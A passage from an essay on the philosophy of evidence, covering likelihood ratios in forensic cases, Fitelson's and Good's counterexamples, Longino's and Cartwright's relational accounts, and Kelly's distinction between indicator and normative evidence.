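The judges also switched between two questions. Keeley estimated how probable the particle was if George was guilty and if he was innocent. But the judges wrote that "there was an even chance that it had resulted from innocent contamination", which is a claim about where the particle came from. If the only alternative was that it came from a shot George fired at Dando, there was at least an even chance that he was the murderer. Evidence that supported that conclusion would hardly be neutral unless the jury already thought his guilt that probable.

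The particle could have been weak evidence of guilt. Suppose that a stray particle gets into a coat like George's one time in 100, regardless of who shot Dando, and that the shooting would also leave a lasting particle in the gunman's pocket one time in 100. If George is guilty, the particle could have come from either source, so the probability of finding a single particle is about 2 in 100. If he is innocent, the probability is about 1 in 100, which makes the ratio about 2. This calculation doesn't apply if Keeley meant the figures in his table literally, because they already allow for both sources.

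Fenton and colleagues did not claim that George was guilty, and they declined to comment on the case as a whole. They accepted that the particle may have been much weaker evidence than the first jury had been led to think, which could have been enough to make the conviction unsafe.

### When a ratio of 1 is not neutral

A simpler case shows why it matters whether the two claims cover every possibility. Suppose only Ann, Ben and Carl had keys to an office safe, and exactly one of them, each equally likely, stole cash from it. Ann and Ben work in a carpentry workshop, and Carl works in accounts. The police find sawdust on the safe. The probability of this is 0.1 if Ann is the thief, 0.1 if Ben is, and 0.01 if Carl is.

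An expert who compares Ann with Ben will report a likelihood ratio of 1, but the sawdust still raises the probability that Ann is the thief from 33% to 48%. In 3,000 such thefts, 1,000 each by Ann, Ben and Carl, there would be sawdust after 100 of Ann's, 100 of Ben's and 10 of Carl's, so Ann would be responsible for 100 of the 210 thefts with sawdust. The right ratio for the claim that Ann is the thief compares the probability of sawdust if she is, 0.1, with the probability if she is *not*, which is the average of 0.1 and 0.01, or 0.055. That ratio is about 1.8.

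Under the law of likelihood, evidence can favour a rival over a claim even when it makes that claim more probable. If the probability of sawdust were 0.15 for Ben, the sawdust would favour Ben over Ann by a factor of 1.5, but Ann's probability would still rise from 33% to 38%.

Evidence with a ratio of 1 can also count against both claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Fred and Bill try to rob a man, who is struck on the head and dies. The claims are that Fred struck the fatal blow and that Bill did. We then learn that the victim had a heart attack six months earlier. The heart attack is equally probable under either claim, but it makes both less probable, because the man may not have died from the blow.

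A likelihoodist can accept all of this. The sawdust is neutral between Ann and Ben, and it favours each of them over Carl by a factor of 10. Nobody who knows all three comparisons will be misled. But if an expert gives a court only the comparison between Ann and Ben, the court can easily conclude that the sawdust is neutral about Carl too.

Courts could avoid the problem by requiring one claim to be the denial of the other, but such pairs can be hard to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of how probable a certain bloodstain would be if the accused did *not* hit the victim, which depends on whether he was there, what he was doing and much else. In a paternity case, an expert normally compares the accused with an unrelated man, though one of the accused's relatives might be the father. The Royal Statistical Society requires only that the two claims cannot both be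 true.

This freedom also creates a problem, because somebody can invent a rival that fits the information perfectly. If DNA at the scene matches a suspect, the defence could propose that it came from an unknown person with the same DNA profile. The match is certain under both claims, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Any claim has rivals like this. Very few people share the suspect's profile, so the invented rival was improbable from the start, but the law of likelihood leaves out prior probabilities.

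Biedermann, Hicks and colleagues (2014) responded to Fenton's group in *On the use of the likelihood ratio for forensic evaluation*, and Fenton, Lagnado and colleagues (2014) replied in the same journal. Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, still define the likelihood ratio by comparing a claim with its denial, whereas likelihoodists are free to compare any two rival claims.

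### Fitelson's card

The American philosopher Branden Fitelson has a counterexample to the law itself. Someone draws a card from a well-shuffled pack and reveals only that it is a spade. One claim is that the card is the ace of spades, and another is that it is black. The ace of spades is certain to be a spade, while a black card has an even chance of being one. The law therefore implies that the information favours the first claim over the second by a factor of 2. But the information proves that the card is black and leaves only one chance in 13 that it is the ace of spades.

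One reply is that these claims are not rivals, since the ace of spades is a black card. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* states the law only for pairs of claims that cannot both be true, which excludes Fitelson's example.

A similar example still works under this restriction. The card cannot be both the ace of spades and "some other black card". Twelve of the other 25 black cards are spades, so the likelihoods are 1 and 0.48, and under the law, the evidence still favours the ace by a factor of about 2.1. Yet the probability of some other black card rises from 48% to 92%, while that of the ace rises only from 2% to 8%.

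A likelihoodist could say that this is the correct result. The odds against the ace, compared with its rival, were 25 to 1 and are now 12 to 1, so the information has moved the comparison in the ace's favour. Royall's distinction between which claim the information favours and which one to believe supports this answer. The answer is consistent, but it uses "favours" in a way that would surprise most people, since anyone who bet on the ace at even odds because the evidence favoured it would usually lose.

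Likelihoodists can also appeal to Royall's restriction to simple claims, since "the card is black" covers 26 different cards. This appeal is less convincing for a well-shuffled pack, where everyone can agree that half of the black cards are spades and that each card is equally likely to come up.

Fitelson defends a more cautious principle, the *weak law of likelihood*. Under this principle, information favours H1 over H2 if it is more probable given H1 than given H2, and no more probable if H1 is false than if H2 is false. The card example fails the second condition. If the card is not the ace of spades, there is a 24% chance that it is a spade, but if it is not black, there is no chance. The weak law therefore doesn't imply that the information favours the ace. Festa and Cevolani show, against Fitelson, that some Bayesian measures of support violate even this principle. The second condition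 also requires the probability of the information if each claim is false, which likelihoodists hoped to do without.

### Rivals that nobody had thought of

Comparing claims also helps to explain how old evidence can seem to weaken when nobody has learned anything new about it. In another of the Royal Statistical Society's invented cases, somebody stamps repeatedly on a victim's head outside a nightclub. The police arrest a man who says he was nowhere near the club. Three findings link his shoe to the attack:

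- The blood on it matches the victim's DNA, with a ratio of 1,000.
- Its sole matches marks on the victim's face, with a ratio of 50.
- The pattern of the bloodstains has a probability of 0.75 if this shoe did the stamping and 0.002 if another shoe did, a ratio of 375.

If the findings are independent, the ratios multiply to about 18.8 million in favour of the claim that this shoe did the stamping over the claim that some other shoe did.

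The suspect then changes his story and says that he stumbled over the victim while running for a taxi and may have kicked the head once by accident. This story also explains why the victim's blood is on his shoe, so the DNA match now does little to separate the two sides. The pattern of the stains may still favour the prosecution, since repeated stamping would probably leave a different pattern from a single kick, but the combined ratio could be far smaller. The figure of 18.8 million is still correct for the original pair of claims, but it is of little use to the jury now that the suspect no longer denies that the shoe was there.

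Something similar can happen in science. Many organisms have features that suit them to their surroundings, and one explanation is that God designed those features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Darwin's theory of natural selection weakened the support these features gave to the idea of design simply by offering another explanation, even for someone who saw no reason to prefer Darwin's.

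Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a naturalist who has never heard of natural selection thinks that design and chance are equally probable. She puts the probability of such well-adapted organisms at 0.8 given design and 0.001 given chance. Their existence then raises the probability of design from 50% to 99.9%. Now suppose she had also considered natural selection from the start, giving each of the three explanations a probability of one third and putting the probability of such organisms given natural selection at 0.8 too. Their existence would then have raised the probability of design only from 33% to 50%.

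She can't use Bayes' rule to get from the first calculation to the second, because the rule applies when she learns new information, not when she thinks of a new claim. She could have reserved some probability for explanations that nobody had thought of, but she would then have needed to know how probable well-adapted organisms were under an unknown explanation.

Some philosophers hold that a person's evidence determines what she is justified in believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, if hearing of natural selection changes how strongly the naturalist should believe in design, it must also change her evidence. A full description of her evidence would have to include the rival claims she knows about, as well as what she has observed of plants and animals.

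Likelihoodists do not need to say this. In the example, the organisms favoured design over chance by a factor of 800 before Darwin, and they still do. They have never favoured design over natural selection, although nobody had made that comparison before Darwin. This keeps the evidence fixed, but likelihoodists can then say only how well the organisms support design compared with the rivals that someone has thought of so far, not how well they support it overall.

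## Evidence as information tied to a claim by background beliefs

Every likelihood in the examples so far, including the chance of finding muddy boots in the hall after a walk, rested on somebody's beliefs about how things are connected. Someone who knew nothing about mud or boots could study the pair in the hall and find no reason to connect them with a walk. Some philosophers conclude that such beliefs, besides supplying numbers for a calculation, are what turn information into evidence.

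### Red spots and a grey hat

The American philosopher Helen Longino made the classic argument for this view in *Evidence and Hypothesis* (1979). She asked what leads people to take something as evidence at all, rather than what makes evidence good.

Longino starts from the remark that "states of affairs do not carry labels". Nothing about the red spots on a child's stomach shows whether they are related to measles, to lunch or to the colour of the moon. To take them as evidence of measles, a parent must believe that spots and measles are connected. Longino holds that this belief, not any real connection, explains the parent's conclusion. That seems right, since people can be persuaded by an imaginary connection but not by one they have never heard of. So people with different beliefs can take the same spots as evidence for different claims.

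Longino varies the background beliefs in the example. A mother might take her daughter's red spots as evidence of measles because she believes they are a symptom of it. Or she might know nothing about symptoms but trust a fortune teller, who told her that if spots appeared on a certain day, her daughter would have a disease called measles. The spots and the claim are the same in both cases, but the belief connecting them is different. If the mother thought that red spots came from a stomach disorder, she would take them as evidence of that instead, and someone who associated red spots with health and good luck would take them as evidence that the girl was well.

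In another example, two men walk into a house, see a grey hat on the bannister and conclude that Jones is there. The first believes that only Jones owns a hat of that shade. The second has never noticed the colour of Jones's hat but believes that Jones always throws it on the bannister in just that way. If the hat had been on a rack, only the first man would have drawn the conclusion. Now suppose the second man believes instead that Smith throws his hat like that. Then the first man would conclude that Jones is there and the second that Smith is, because one relies on the hat's colour and the other on its position. A referee suggested to Longino that the strength of evidence also depends on background beliefs. The colour is better evidence than the position only if the shade is harder to reproduce than the throw.

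Longino compares background beliefs to the oxygen in a room where somebody strikes a match. People say that striking the match caused the flame and don't mention the oxygen, though there would have been no flame without it. In the same way, people cite the spots as evidence and leave out the belief about measles.

Longino argues that evidence depends on background beliefs in science too, as it does with hats and rashes. She gives a simplified example from astronomy. Day and night alternate at a steady rate. This is evidence that the earth spins at a steady rate for someone who already believes that the earth goes round the sun, but evidence that the sun moves at a steady rate for someone who believes that the sun goes round the earth. She finds the same pattern in the Michelson-Morley experiment of the late nineteenth century, which failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the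 medium that was supposed to carry light. Within Einstein's theory, the result was evidence that there is no ether, but some physicists who still believed in the ether took it as decisive evidence that objects contract as they move through it.

In the day and night example, a steady alternation is just as probable if the earth spins steadily as if the sun circles steadily, so the likelihood ratio between those two claims is 1. Each astronomer can use the observation to work out the rate of the motion he already believes in, but not as evidence against the other's view. Their background beliefs determine which claims the observation helps each of them to settle, but they can still agree that it doesn't favor either side of their dispute.

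### Good's crows

The philosopher Carl Hempel hoped to define the relation between evidence and claim without background beliefs. He wanted a rule for telling from the form of two sentences whether one confirms the other, as logicians can tell whether one follows from the other. On his rule, "this is a crow and it is black" confirms "all crows are black". One strange result is that a white elephant confirms that all grass is green, because it is neither grass nor green. Hempel accepted this.

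Longino mainly objects that Hempel's rule requires a claim and the statement of its evidence to share terms, which they rarely do in science. Physicists support claims about electrons with statements about tracks in cloud chambers and lines in spectra, and those statements don't mention electrons. Only background beliefs about how electrons produce tracks connect the statements to the claims. She allows that the rule may work for simple generalisations, where the only background belief needed is that observed cases are a guide to the rest.

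Even there, it can fail. I. J. Good's black crow, which counts against the claim that all crows are black, comes from a one-page note, Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black crows | 100 | 1,000 |
| White crows | 0 | 1 |
| Other birds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that a random bird is a black crow | 1 in 10,001 | About 1 in 1,001 |

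Someone picks a bird at random from all the birds in our world, and it is a black crow. Picking a black crow is about ten times as probable in World 2 as in World 1. If the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, the probability that we are in World 1, and therefore that all crows are black, falls from 50% to about 9%.

Good splits the evidence into two parts, the bird's being a crow and the crow's being black. With H for the claim that all crows are black, the weights of evidence add up:

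W(H : black crow) = W(H : crow) + W(H : black, given that it is a crow)

In bits, this is about −3.322 + 0.001 = −3.321. The crow's colour counts very slightly in favour of the claim, because every crow in World 1 is black, while one in 1,001 in World 2 is white. But the fact that the bird is a crow counts against the claim, because crows are ten times as common in World 2.

The result therefore depends on how the bird was chosen. If somebody had picked it at random from the crows alone, only the small positive weight would remain, and the black crow would favour World 1 by a factor of 1.001. To tell whether the crow is evidence for or against the claim, people need to know what the two worlds contain and which group the bird was picked from, and they can't learn either by looking at the crow.

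Hempel (1967) replied in the same journal with *The White Shoe*, which argued that Good had not addressed Hempel's rule. The rule concerned the sentence "this is a crow and it is black" taken entirely by itself, whereas Good had added a great deal of information about the two worlds. Hempel pointed out that a longer statement can count against a claim even if part of it, taken alone, would support it. For example, "this crow is black and that crow is white" counts against the claim that all crows are black, but he thought it undeniable that the black crow alone supports the claim.

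This reply saves the rule only for people who disregard everything else they know. Someone with no beliefs about how common crows are, or about how the bird was chosen, would have no likelihoods to compare, and it is hard to see what would make the support undeniable. Hempel also made a point that fits with Longino's hat. A black crow may have an albino sister, so the same bird confirms "all crows are black" under one description and refutes it under another. He concluded that descriptions, not objects, confirm claims. But people have to choose which description to use, and their choice depends partly on what they believe is connected with what.

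### Questions, data and arguments

Other philosophers put less weight on what people believe and more on what they do with information. R. G. Collingwood, an Oxford philosopher and archaeologist of Roman Britain, explained his view in *The Idea of History* with a detective story. Someone has stabbed John Doe at his desk, and the rector's daughter tells the police that she did it. The constable doesn't believe her, because she has neither the strength nor the knowledge of anatomy. A historian who works by collecting reliable statements, which Collingwood called "scissors-and-paste" history, would discard her statement. The constable instead asks why she would say it, and concludes that she is shielding her young man, Richard Roe. Her false statement is evidence for the true claim that she suspects him.

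A detective inspector then clears Roe. Roe's shoes were muddy that night, there is no mud in Doe's study, and the murderer would hardly have stopped to take his shoes off. No one would list the absence of mud as a clue until someone asked whether Roe had been in the room. Collingwood concluded that "question and evidence, in history, are correlative", and that everything in the world is potential evidence for any subject.

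He said both that anything is evidence "which is used as evidence" and that anything is evidence if it "enables you to answer your question", but the two are not equivalent. A bad detective who convicts people by the shape of their ears has evidence against them on the first wording but not on the second, because ears don't enable him to find the murderer. The second is more plausible, but it requires a real connection between the information and the answer, as well as somebody's question.

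Brown (2015), in *The Functional Complexity of Scientific Evidence*, develops a similar idea into a general theory he calls dynamic evidential functionalism. He holds that things are evidence because of their function in a particular inquiry, not because of what they are made of or how certain they are. He also thinks philosophers have focused too much on one function, supporting a claim, and have treated that support as timeless even though an inquiry has a beginning, a middle and an end.

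In *What Counts as Scientific Data?* (2015), Sabina Leonelli, who studies how biologists share their results, extends the relational view from evidence to data. She rejects the ladder described earlier, on which data sit at the bottom and are the same for everyone. She defines data as any product of research that people treat as potential evidence for some claim and can pass around. A colony of genetically engineered mice can be data for a claim about how a gene affects behaviour, and so can videos of the mice, samples of their blood and notes on what they did. The same data can also support claims about quite different phenomena. She therefore thinks it makes no sense to ask which objects are data in the abstract.

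Sharing data matters to Leonelli because other people need to check scientific claims. Sharing also changes the data. When biologists copy DNA sequences into a database, they choose among several file formats, and the choice affects what later users can do with the sequences. Her definition doesn't require anyone to have a particular claim in mind when collecting data, only to expect that the data may be useful (whether a claim has to come first is a separate dispute). She thinks scientists, not her definition, should determine whether it is right to treat something as evidence.

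The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright argues in *Evidence, Argument and Prediction* (2013) that a well-established fact is evidence for a claim only relative to a good argument in which it is a premise. A good argument has true premises, and its conclusion must follow from them by deduction. Evidence is therefore a relation between a fact, a claim and an argument. The argument's other premises take the place of Longino's background beliefs, but they must be true, not just believed.

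Cartwright uses this theory to criticise how governments treat randomised trials, in which researchers decide by lot who gets a treatment. Suppose a trial in one city finds that free school breakfasts raise test scores. She would write the score of pupil i as:

y(i) = a + b(i)x(i) + z(i)

Here x(i) is whether the pupil gets the breakfast, z(i) covers separate causes of the score, and b(i) is how much difference the breakfast makes to that pupil. b(i) depends on things such as whether the pupil would otherwise go hungry. An ideal trial measures the average of b(i) among the pupils in the trial. If that average is above zero, the breakfasts helped at least some of them.

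An official in a second city wants to know whether breakfasts will help there. Cartwright says the trial is evidence that they will only if two more premises are true. Breakfasts must be able to affect scores in the second city if they did so in the first, and at least some pupils there must have whatever else breakfasts need to work. If every pupil in the second city already eats well at home, the second premise is false and the trial is no evidence that breakfasts will help, however well the researchers ran it. Cartwright notes that organisations that collect trials carefully check how the trials were designed, but nobody keeps a comparable collection of information about these further premises.

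Her standard has some surprising consequences, most of which she accepts. Other philosophers offer a man's taking birth control pills as an obvious case of something that is *not* evidence, but in her view it is excellent evidence that he won't get pregnant. (Her argument assumes that nobody who takes the pills gets pregnant. The pills sometimes fail, so by her own standard the argument needs a more careful premise.) More seriously, there can never be evidence for a false claim, because a valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion. If the shopkeeper's banknote did not come from the ransom, the number on the police list was never evidence that it did. The police could not know that the number was evidence until they knew that the note came from the ransom. Cartwright replies that people can still speak loosely of evidence on both sides when each side has a plausible argument,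 but then most of what people call evidence would be evidence only in this loose sense.

### Which facts to look for

Julian Reiss, another philosopher of science, makes a similar complaint in *What's Wrong With Our Theories of Evidence?* (2014). He considers a correlation between smoking and lung cancer. Deducing from it that smoking causes cancer requires the premise that no third factor causes both. Nobody can prove this premise, because nobody can list every possible third factor. Researchers can only rule out the factors they know about and consider relevant, and these differ from case to case. Reiss thinks that putting the premise into a deductive argument hides the work of ruling them out.

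Reiss argues that a theory of evidence should explain which kinds of facts bear on a claim, which he calls *support*, and how far the facts people have collected entitle them to accept the claim, which he calls *warrant*. A patient's cough supports the claim that he has lung cancer. If a scan then rules out cancer, the claim has no warrant, but Reiss says that the cough still supports it. A doctor needs an account of support to know what to examine and an account of warrant to get from the relevant facts to a diagnosis.

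Reiss thinks Bayesians have at best a theory of warrant. He says the advice to collect whatever raises the probability of a claim is useless, because "facts don't come with probabilities attached". A scientist has to know that a result is relevant before she can decide whether to raise or lower her probability for the claim.

This objection is partly fair. A Bayesian can answer that likelihoods come from background knowledge, and that a doctor who knows how often people with and without cancer cough also knows that a cough is relevant. The definition of evidence represents this knowledge as b. But the definition doesn't specify what the doctor should include in b, and Reiss complains that Bayesians never work out how a change in b makes something evidence when it wasn't before. Good's crow example does show this for one case, but only because Good specified the two worlds completely.

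A recent medical dispute suggests that the choice of which facts to look for matters in practice. American troops in Iraq, Afghanistan and the surrounding region breathed smoke from open pits where their bases burned plastics, batteries and other waste. In 2020 the US National Academies found "inadequate or insufficient evidence" of an association between airborne hazards in the region and certain lung diseases. Four years later another team re-examined the same research along with newer studies and concluded that deployment did increase the risk of some of these diseases. Parrott, Chakraborty and colleagues, who belonged to that team, say in *An abductive inferential system approach to weight of evidence syntheses* (2026) that the newer studies contributed to the different conclusion, but that the main reason for it was a different method of inference.

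Parrott and colleagues took from Reiss the idea of deciding first which kinds of facts would bear on the claim. According to them, the National Academies had relied almost entirely on studies of disease rates among troops and veterans. But nobody had measured how much smoke each soldier breathed, and nobody can do so now. Parrott and colleagues listed other things that should be true if the smoke caused disease. For example, the toxins should have been present at the bases, particles of them should be more common in the lungs of soldiers who had been there, and civilians who breathe similar pollution should have more lung disease. Each of these counts as evidence only for someone who believes it is connected with the claim. The case isn't a clean test, because the second team had more studies as well as a different method, and the explanation of the difference comes from that team.

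### The charge of relativism

If evidence depends on background beliefs, and people are free to believe different things, it might seem that anyone can have evidence for anything. The mother who trusts the fortune teller would have evidence of measles just as a doctor does. Collingwood gave an extreme example in an earlier essay, *The Limits of Historical Knowledge*, remarking that everything is evidence for Plato's theory of Ideas if you believe the theory, and against it if you don't. Longino later raised the worry herself, wondering in a passage that Levisohn (2001) quotes what protects scientists' choice of theories from subjective elements hidden in their background assumptions.

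In 1979 she accepted part of the charge, writing that anyone who thinks we learn about the world only through evidence and direct perception must be a thorough relativist about what is evidence for what. But she denied that this makes science irrational. She also rejected a more radical view, which she attributed to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, that scientists with different theories see different things when they look at the same experiment and so have no common evidence to argue about.

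Her counterexample is the discovery of oxygen. Joseph Priestley heated a compound of mercury and found that it gave off an air in which things burned unusually well. He believed that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston, and he took the lively burning as evidence that this air had been emptied of phlogiston and could absorb more. Antoine Lavoisier believed that metals combine with part of the air when heated, and he took the release of the air and its unusual properties as evidence of a new gas. But Lavoisier at first worked from Priestley's own description of the experiment, so Priestley must have described it in terms that someone with a rival theory could understand and use.

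If people can share a description of the facts, they can also say which background beliefs lead them to different conclusions. Longino held that scientists are objective if they both judge evidence consistently with their background beliefs and state those beliefs openly, where others can criticise them.

Good's example suggests another answer to the charge of relativism. Anyone who can do the arithmetic will agree that, given his two worlds and a random choice of bird, a black crow counts against the claim that all crows are black, even if they disagree about whether our world is one of the two. Relativism would require the further assumption that no set of background beliefs is better than another.

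An obvious objection to that assumption is that people can test their background beliefs. A doctor can count how many children with red spots turn out to have measles, someone can count how many of the fortune teller's predictions come true, and the two men in the hall can look for Jones. Longino anticipated this objection and concluded that evidence can't establish "with any finality" whether a background belief is correct, because the tests rely on background beliefs too. A count of children with spots is evidence about spots and measles only for someone who holds further beliefs, such as that the measles test is reliable. Those beliefs would need evidence too, and so on without end.

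That is true, but finality is a demanding standard. Cartwright faces the same regress, since every premise in her arguments needs its own argument, and she isn't troubled by it. She borrows the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath's comparison of people reasoning to sailors who can never bring their boat into dry dock and must repair it at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Cartwright recommends stopping at claims that are well established and being more cautious when there are none. The regress also matters less when two people disagree about one background belief but share the beliefs needed to test it. The mother and the doctor may disagree about fortune tellers and still agree on how to count correct predictions. If they share no such beliefs, testing won't help them, but disagreements that deep are rare.

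### From "taken as evidence" to "is evidence"

The other reply to the charge is that being taken as evidence is different from being evidence. A mother can take red spots as a sign of good luck, but that doesn't make them one. Nearly all of Longino's examples concern what people *take* as evidence, and she is surely right about them.

After the examples of the spots and the hat, she concludes that since taking something to be evidence depends on background assumptions, "x's being evidence for h is similarly a function of background assumptions". As it stands, this doesn't follow. People's beliefs about mushrooms affect which ones they take to be poisonous, but a death cap is poisonous whatever they believe.

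Near the end of her paper, Longino gives a better argument for this point. Suppose someone says that one of two disputing parties has a false background belief, so only the other has real evidence. To find out which party's belief is false, we would need evidence about the background beliefs, and people would take that as evidence only in the light of further beliefs. She concludes that anyone who separates what is evidence from what people take to be evidence must suppose that we can discover whether background beliefs are true without relying on evidence.

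This argument is about what people can find out. Even if the two men never learned whose hat was on the bannister, the hat would still either belong to Jones or not, and at most one of them would be right about which man throws his hat like that. A distinction can be real even if nobody can always tell which side of it a case falls on. Longino is also more cautious in her closing pages, where she leaves open whether evidence can be separated from the beliefs of a person or community. She says this depends on whether there are standards other than evidence for accepting background beliefs.

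Her step would hold if evidence were a status that people give to things, as a club makes someone a member by admitting them. She does write that we "assign the status of evidence" to objects and states of affairs. On this reading, no inference is needed, because being evidence is the same as being taken as evidence. But then the word is of little use to the mother. When the mother asks a doctor whether the spots are evidence of measles, she already knows what she takes them to be and wants to learn something about her daughter's health.

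Cartwright keeps the connecting premises but requires them to be true, so what counts as evidence depends on how the world is and not on who is assessing it. Reiss objects to any such requirement because scientists can't simply see whether background assumptions are true, and he wants a definition whose conditions they can check. In his view, whether something is evidence depends both on how the world works and on what we know about it. Fingerprints on a murder weapon would not be evidence of who used it if fingers had no ridges, and he says they also would not be evidence if nobody had developed fingerprint identification in the late nineteenth century.

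The second half of that is harder to accept. Suppose a murderer left clear fingerprints on a knife in 1850 and the family kept it untouched in a box. Fifty years later, an examiner could have matched the fingerprints to ones the same man had left in ink on a dated letter. No detective in 1850 could have used them, even though the marks were the same then and had come from the same hand. People who think some things are signs of others regardless of what anyone believes would say the family had evidence in the box all along.

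## Evidence that exists before anyone has a claim in mind

Medicine has a real case similar to the invented one of the family with the knife in a box. In 1896 the New York paediatrician Henry Koplik described the spots that now bear his name, but children had presumably been getting them for as long as they had been getting measles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on evidence, Thomas Kelly says the most natural way to read "Koplik spots are evidence of measles" is as a discovery about the world. On that reading, the spots were evidence of measles long before Koplik discovered that they were.

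This view easily explains why evidence is worth having. Anyone who wants to know which children have measles needs to know which signs actually accompany the disease, and that doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

### Veridical evidence

Peter Achinstein, who objected that a champion's swim is no evidence that he will drown, has worked out the most detailed version of this view. He accepts that people use "evidence" in several weaker senses. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy of Science Matters*, one depends on what somebody takes to be evidence, another on what a person could work out from their own beliefs, and another allows that the evidence may prove misleading. But he holds that scientists want *veridical evidence*. As Newman (2012), in *Thinking about Achinstein's philosophy of science*, sets out the definition, information is veridical evidence for a claim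 if:

- the information, the claim and the background information are all true;
- the information does not logically guarantee the claim;
- there is an explanatory connection between them, meaning that one correctly explains the other or that something else explains both;
- the probability of such a connection, given the information and the background, is more than a half.

Nobody has to know that these conditions hold. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence*, Achinstein writes that a rash may be a sign of a disease "even if the medical experts are completely unaware of the connection".

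It usually takes an investigation to find out whether one thing is evidence for another. Achinstein (2000), in *Why Philosophical Theories of Evidence Are (and Ought To Be) Ignored by Scientists*, complains that the standard theories allow us to settle this by reasoning alone. Hempel's rule, which compares the form of two sentences, is a clear example. But Koplik had to look inside children's mouths to learn what the spots there indicate, because nobody could have learned this by studying sentences about them.

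The requirement that the claim be true is harder to defend. In Achinstein's example, a doctor takes the spots on Sam's belly as evidence of measles, but tests later show that Sam has a rare virus that sometimes causes the same spots. Achinstein concludes that the spots were potential evidence of measles but not veridical evidence. So if two boys in the same town had identical spots and only one had measles, only his spots would be veridical evidence of it.

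Philip Kitcher objects that scientists want their judgments to agree with the evidence, and that Achinstein's definition helps them no more than advice to believe the truth. Achinstein replies that he is defining what "evidence" means, not telling anyone how to recognise it. This is fair, but Newman doubts that veridical evidence is what matters most to scientists, since they often cannot know whether they have it. The case for unnoticed signs doesn't depend on resolving this dispute, because Sam's spots were a sign of measles in the ordinary sense, which allows for misleading signs, and they would have been one even if no doctor had known it.

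### Thermometers and oil drops

In a similar account, the philosopher of science James Woodward (1989) distinguishes data, such as instrument readings, from *phenomena*, the stable features of the world that theories try to explain. Jacoby (2020), in *Data identity and perspectivism*, illustrates this with someone measuring the temperature at which lead samples melt. The results vary because some samples are impure or the thermometer is in the wrong place, and no theory predicts each reading. But the readings cluster where they do because of lead's melting point. If lead melted at a different temperature, the experimenter would have recorded different readings and drawn a different conclusion.

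Woodward thinks this dependence allows data to serve as evidence, whether or not anyone can use them. He remarks that scientists often understand in principle how a phenomenon helped to produce their data but cannot yet get reliable information about it from them. He also points out that people get data wrong by misreading a dial, transposing digits or committing fraud, but can get phenomena wrong in subtler ways, such as overlooking a confounding factor or analysing the numbers badly. Two scientists can therefore agree on every reading and still disagree about what the readings show.

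Jacoby adds a case in which the same data served two inquiries. In the early twentieth century Robert Millikan measured the charge on the electron by timing the fall of charged oil drops, but he published results for only some of the 175 drops in his notebooks. Decades later Allan Franklin went through the notebooks to see whether the unpublished drops would have changed Millikan's conclusion. By then an archive had photographed the pencilled pages onto microfilm, and Franklin used digital copies. Jacoby thinks it would be odd to deny that Franklin was working with Millikan's data, even though Franklin was asking a different question.

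This is awkward for Leonelli's view that what counts as data depends on the inquiry. She can reply that the notebooks were always potential evidence for some claim or other. But then, as Jacoby notes, they are data regardless of which claim somebody uses them to support.

### A sign is a sign of something

Even in these examples, evidence depends on a claim. Koplik spots are a sign of measles, not of a broken arm. The melting temperature readings have several causes, and Woodward treats all of them except the phenomenon of interest as noise. A chemist testing the purity of the samples would want to study the variation that someone measuring the melting point tries to average out. The readings and their causes would be the same for both people, but they would use the readings as evidence about different claims.

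The examples show that evidence can depend on a claim that nobody has thought of. The spots in a child's mouth in 1700 supported the claim that the child had measles even if nobody had considered that claim, just as Leeds was north of London before anyone drew a map.

How good a sign is also depends on the circumstances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Koplik spots appear in 70% of children with measles and in one in 10,000 children without it, wherever they live. The likelihood ratio is 7,000. In an epidemic in which one child in 100 has measles, about 99% of the children with spots have the disease. In a country where only one child in a million has it, fewer than 1% of the children with spots do. The spots are reliable in both places if "reliable" means that they make measles more probable, but only in the epidemic if it means that they are usually right. Neither kind of reliability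 depends on what doctors believe, but the second depends on how common measles is at that place and time, which the statement "Koplik spots are evidence of measles" leaves out.

### Indicator and normative evidence

Kelly asks whether a doctor in 1890 has evidence of measles if she notices the spots in a patient's mouth but has had no chance to learn what they mean. In one sense she does, though she can't recognise it. But she would be unreasonable to become more confident of measles because of the spots, and it seems strange to say that she has evidence she would be wrong to act on.

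Kelly therefore distinguishes two senses of the word. *Indicator evidence* is a sign that actually accompanies what it indicates, whether or not anyone knows this. *Normative evidence* is information that gives a particular person reason to believe a claim. The doctor of 1890 had only indicator evidence, while a doctor who had read Koplik's description had both. Someone can also have only normative evidence. If a respected textbook wrongly lists ridged fingernails as a symptom of liver disease, a student who trusts it has some reason to suspect the disease when she sees ridged nails, even though they are not a sign of it.

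This distinction settles much of the dispute about background beliefs. The family with the knife had indicator evidence of who the murderer was but no normative evidence, because nobody could yet read fingerprints. Reiss's claim that fingerprints were not evidence before anyone developed fingerprint identification is right about normative evidence but wrong about indicator evidence. Longino's examples concern what people take as evidence, so they don't count against the existence of unnoticed signs.

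It leaves open which background matters for normative evidence. Kelly mentions what the person knows, what she believes, and what she *justifiably* believes. The mother who trusts a fortune teller believes that her daughter's spots mean measles. If any belief counts, the spots give her a reason to believe her daughter has measles. If only knowledge or justified belief counts, she still takes the spots as evidence, but they give her no reason to believe it, at least none that depends on the fortune teller. The worry about relativism is therefore serious only if any belief counts.

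The distinction between indicator and normative evidence also doesn't show that people can have evidence without a claim, because indicator evidence indicates something and normative evidence is a reason to believe something. Showing that they can takes a different argument, which starts from what a person already has to reason with.

### The evidence a person has

In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) defend the view that evidence alone determines which beliefs are justified. Believing a claim, disbelieving it or suspending judgment is justified for a person at a given time if and only if that attitude fits the evidence the person has at that time. For example, they say that people should suspend judgment on whether the number of ducks in the world is even, and this holds even for people who have never wondered about it. Feldman and Conee point out that their principle, unlike a rival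 one, also applies to claims a person has never considered. On this view, a person can have evidence that bears on a claim before considering it, or without ever doing so.

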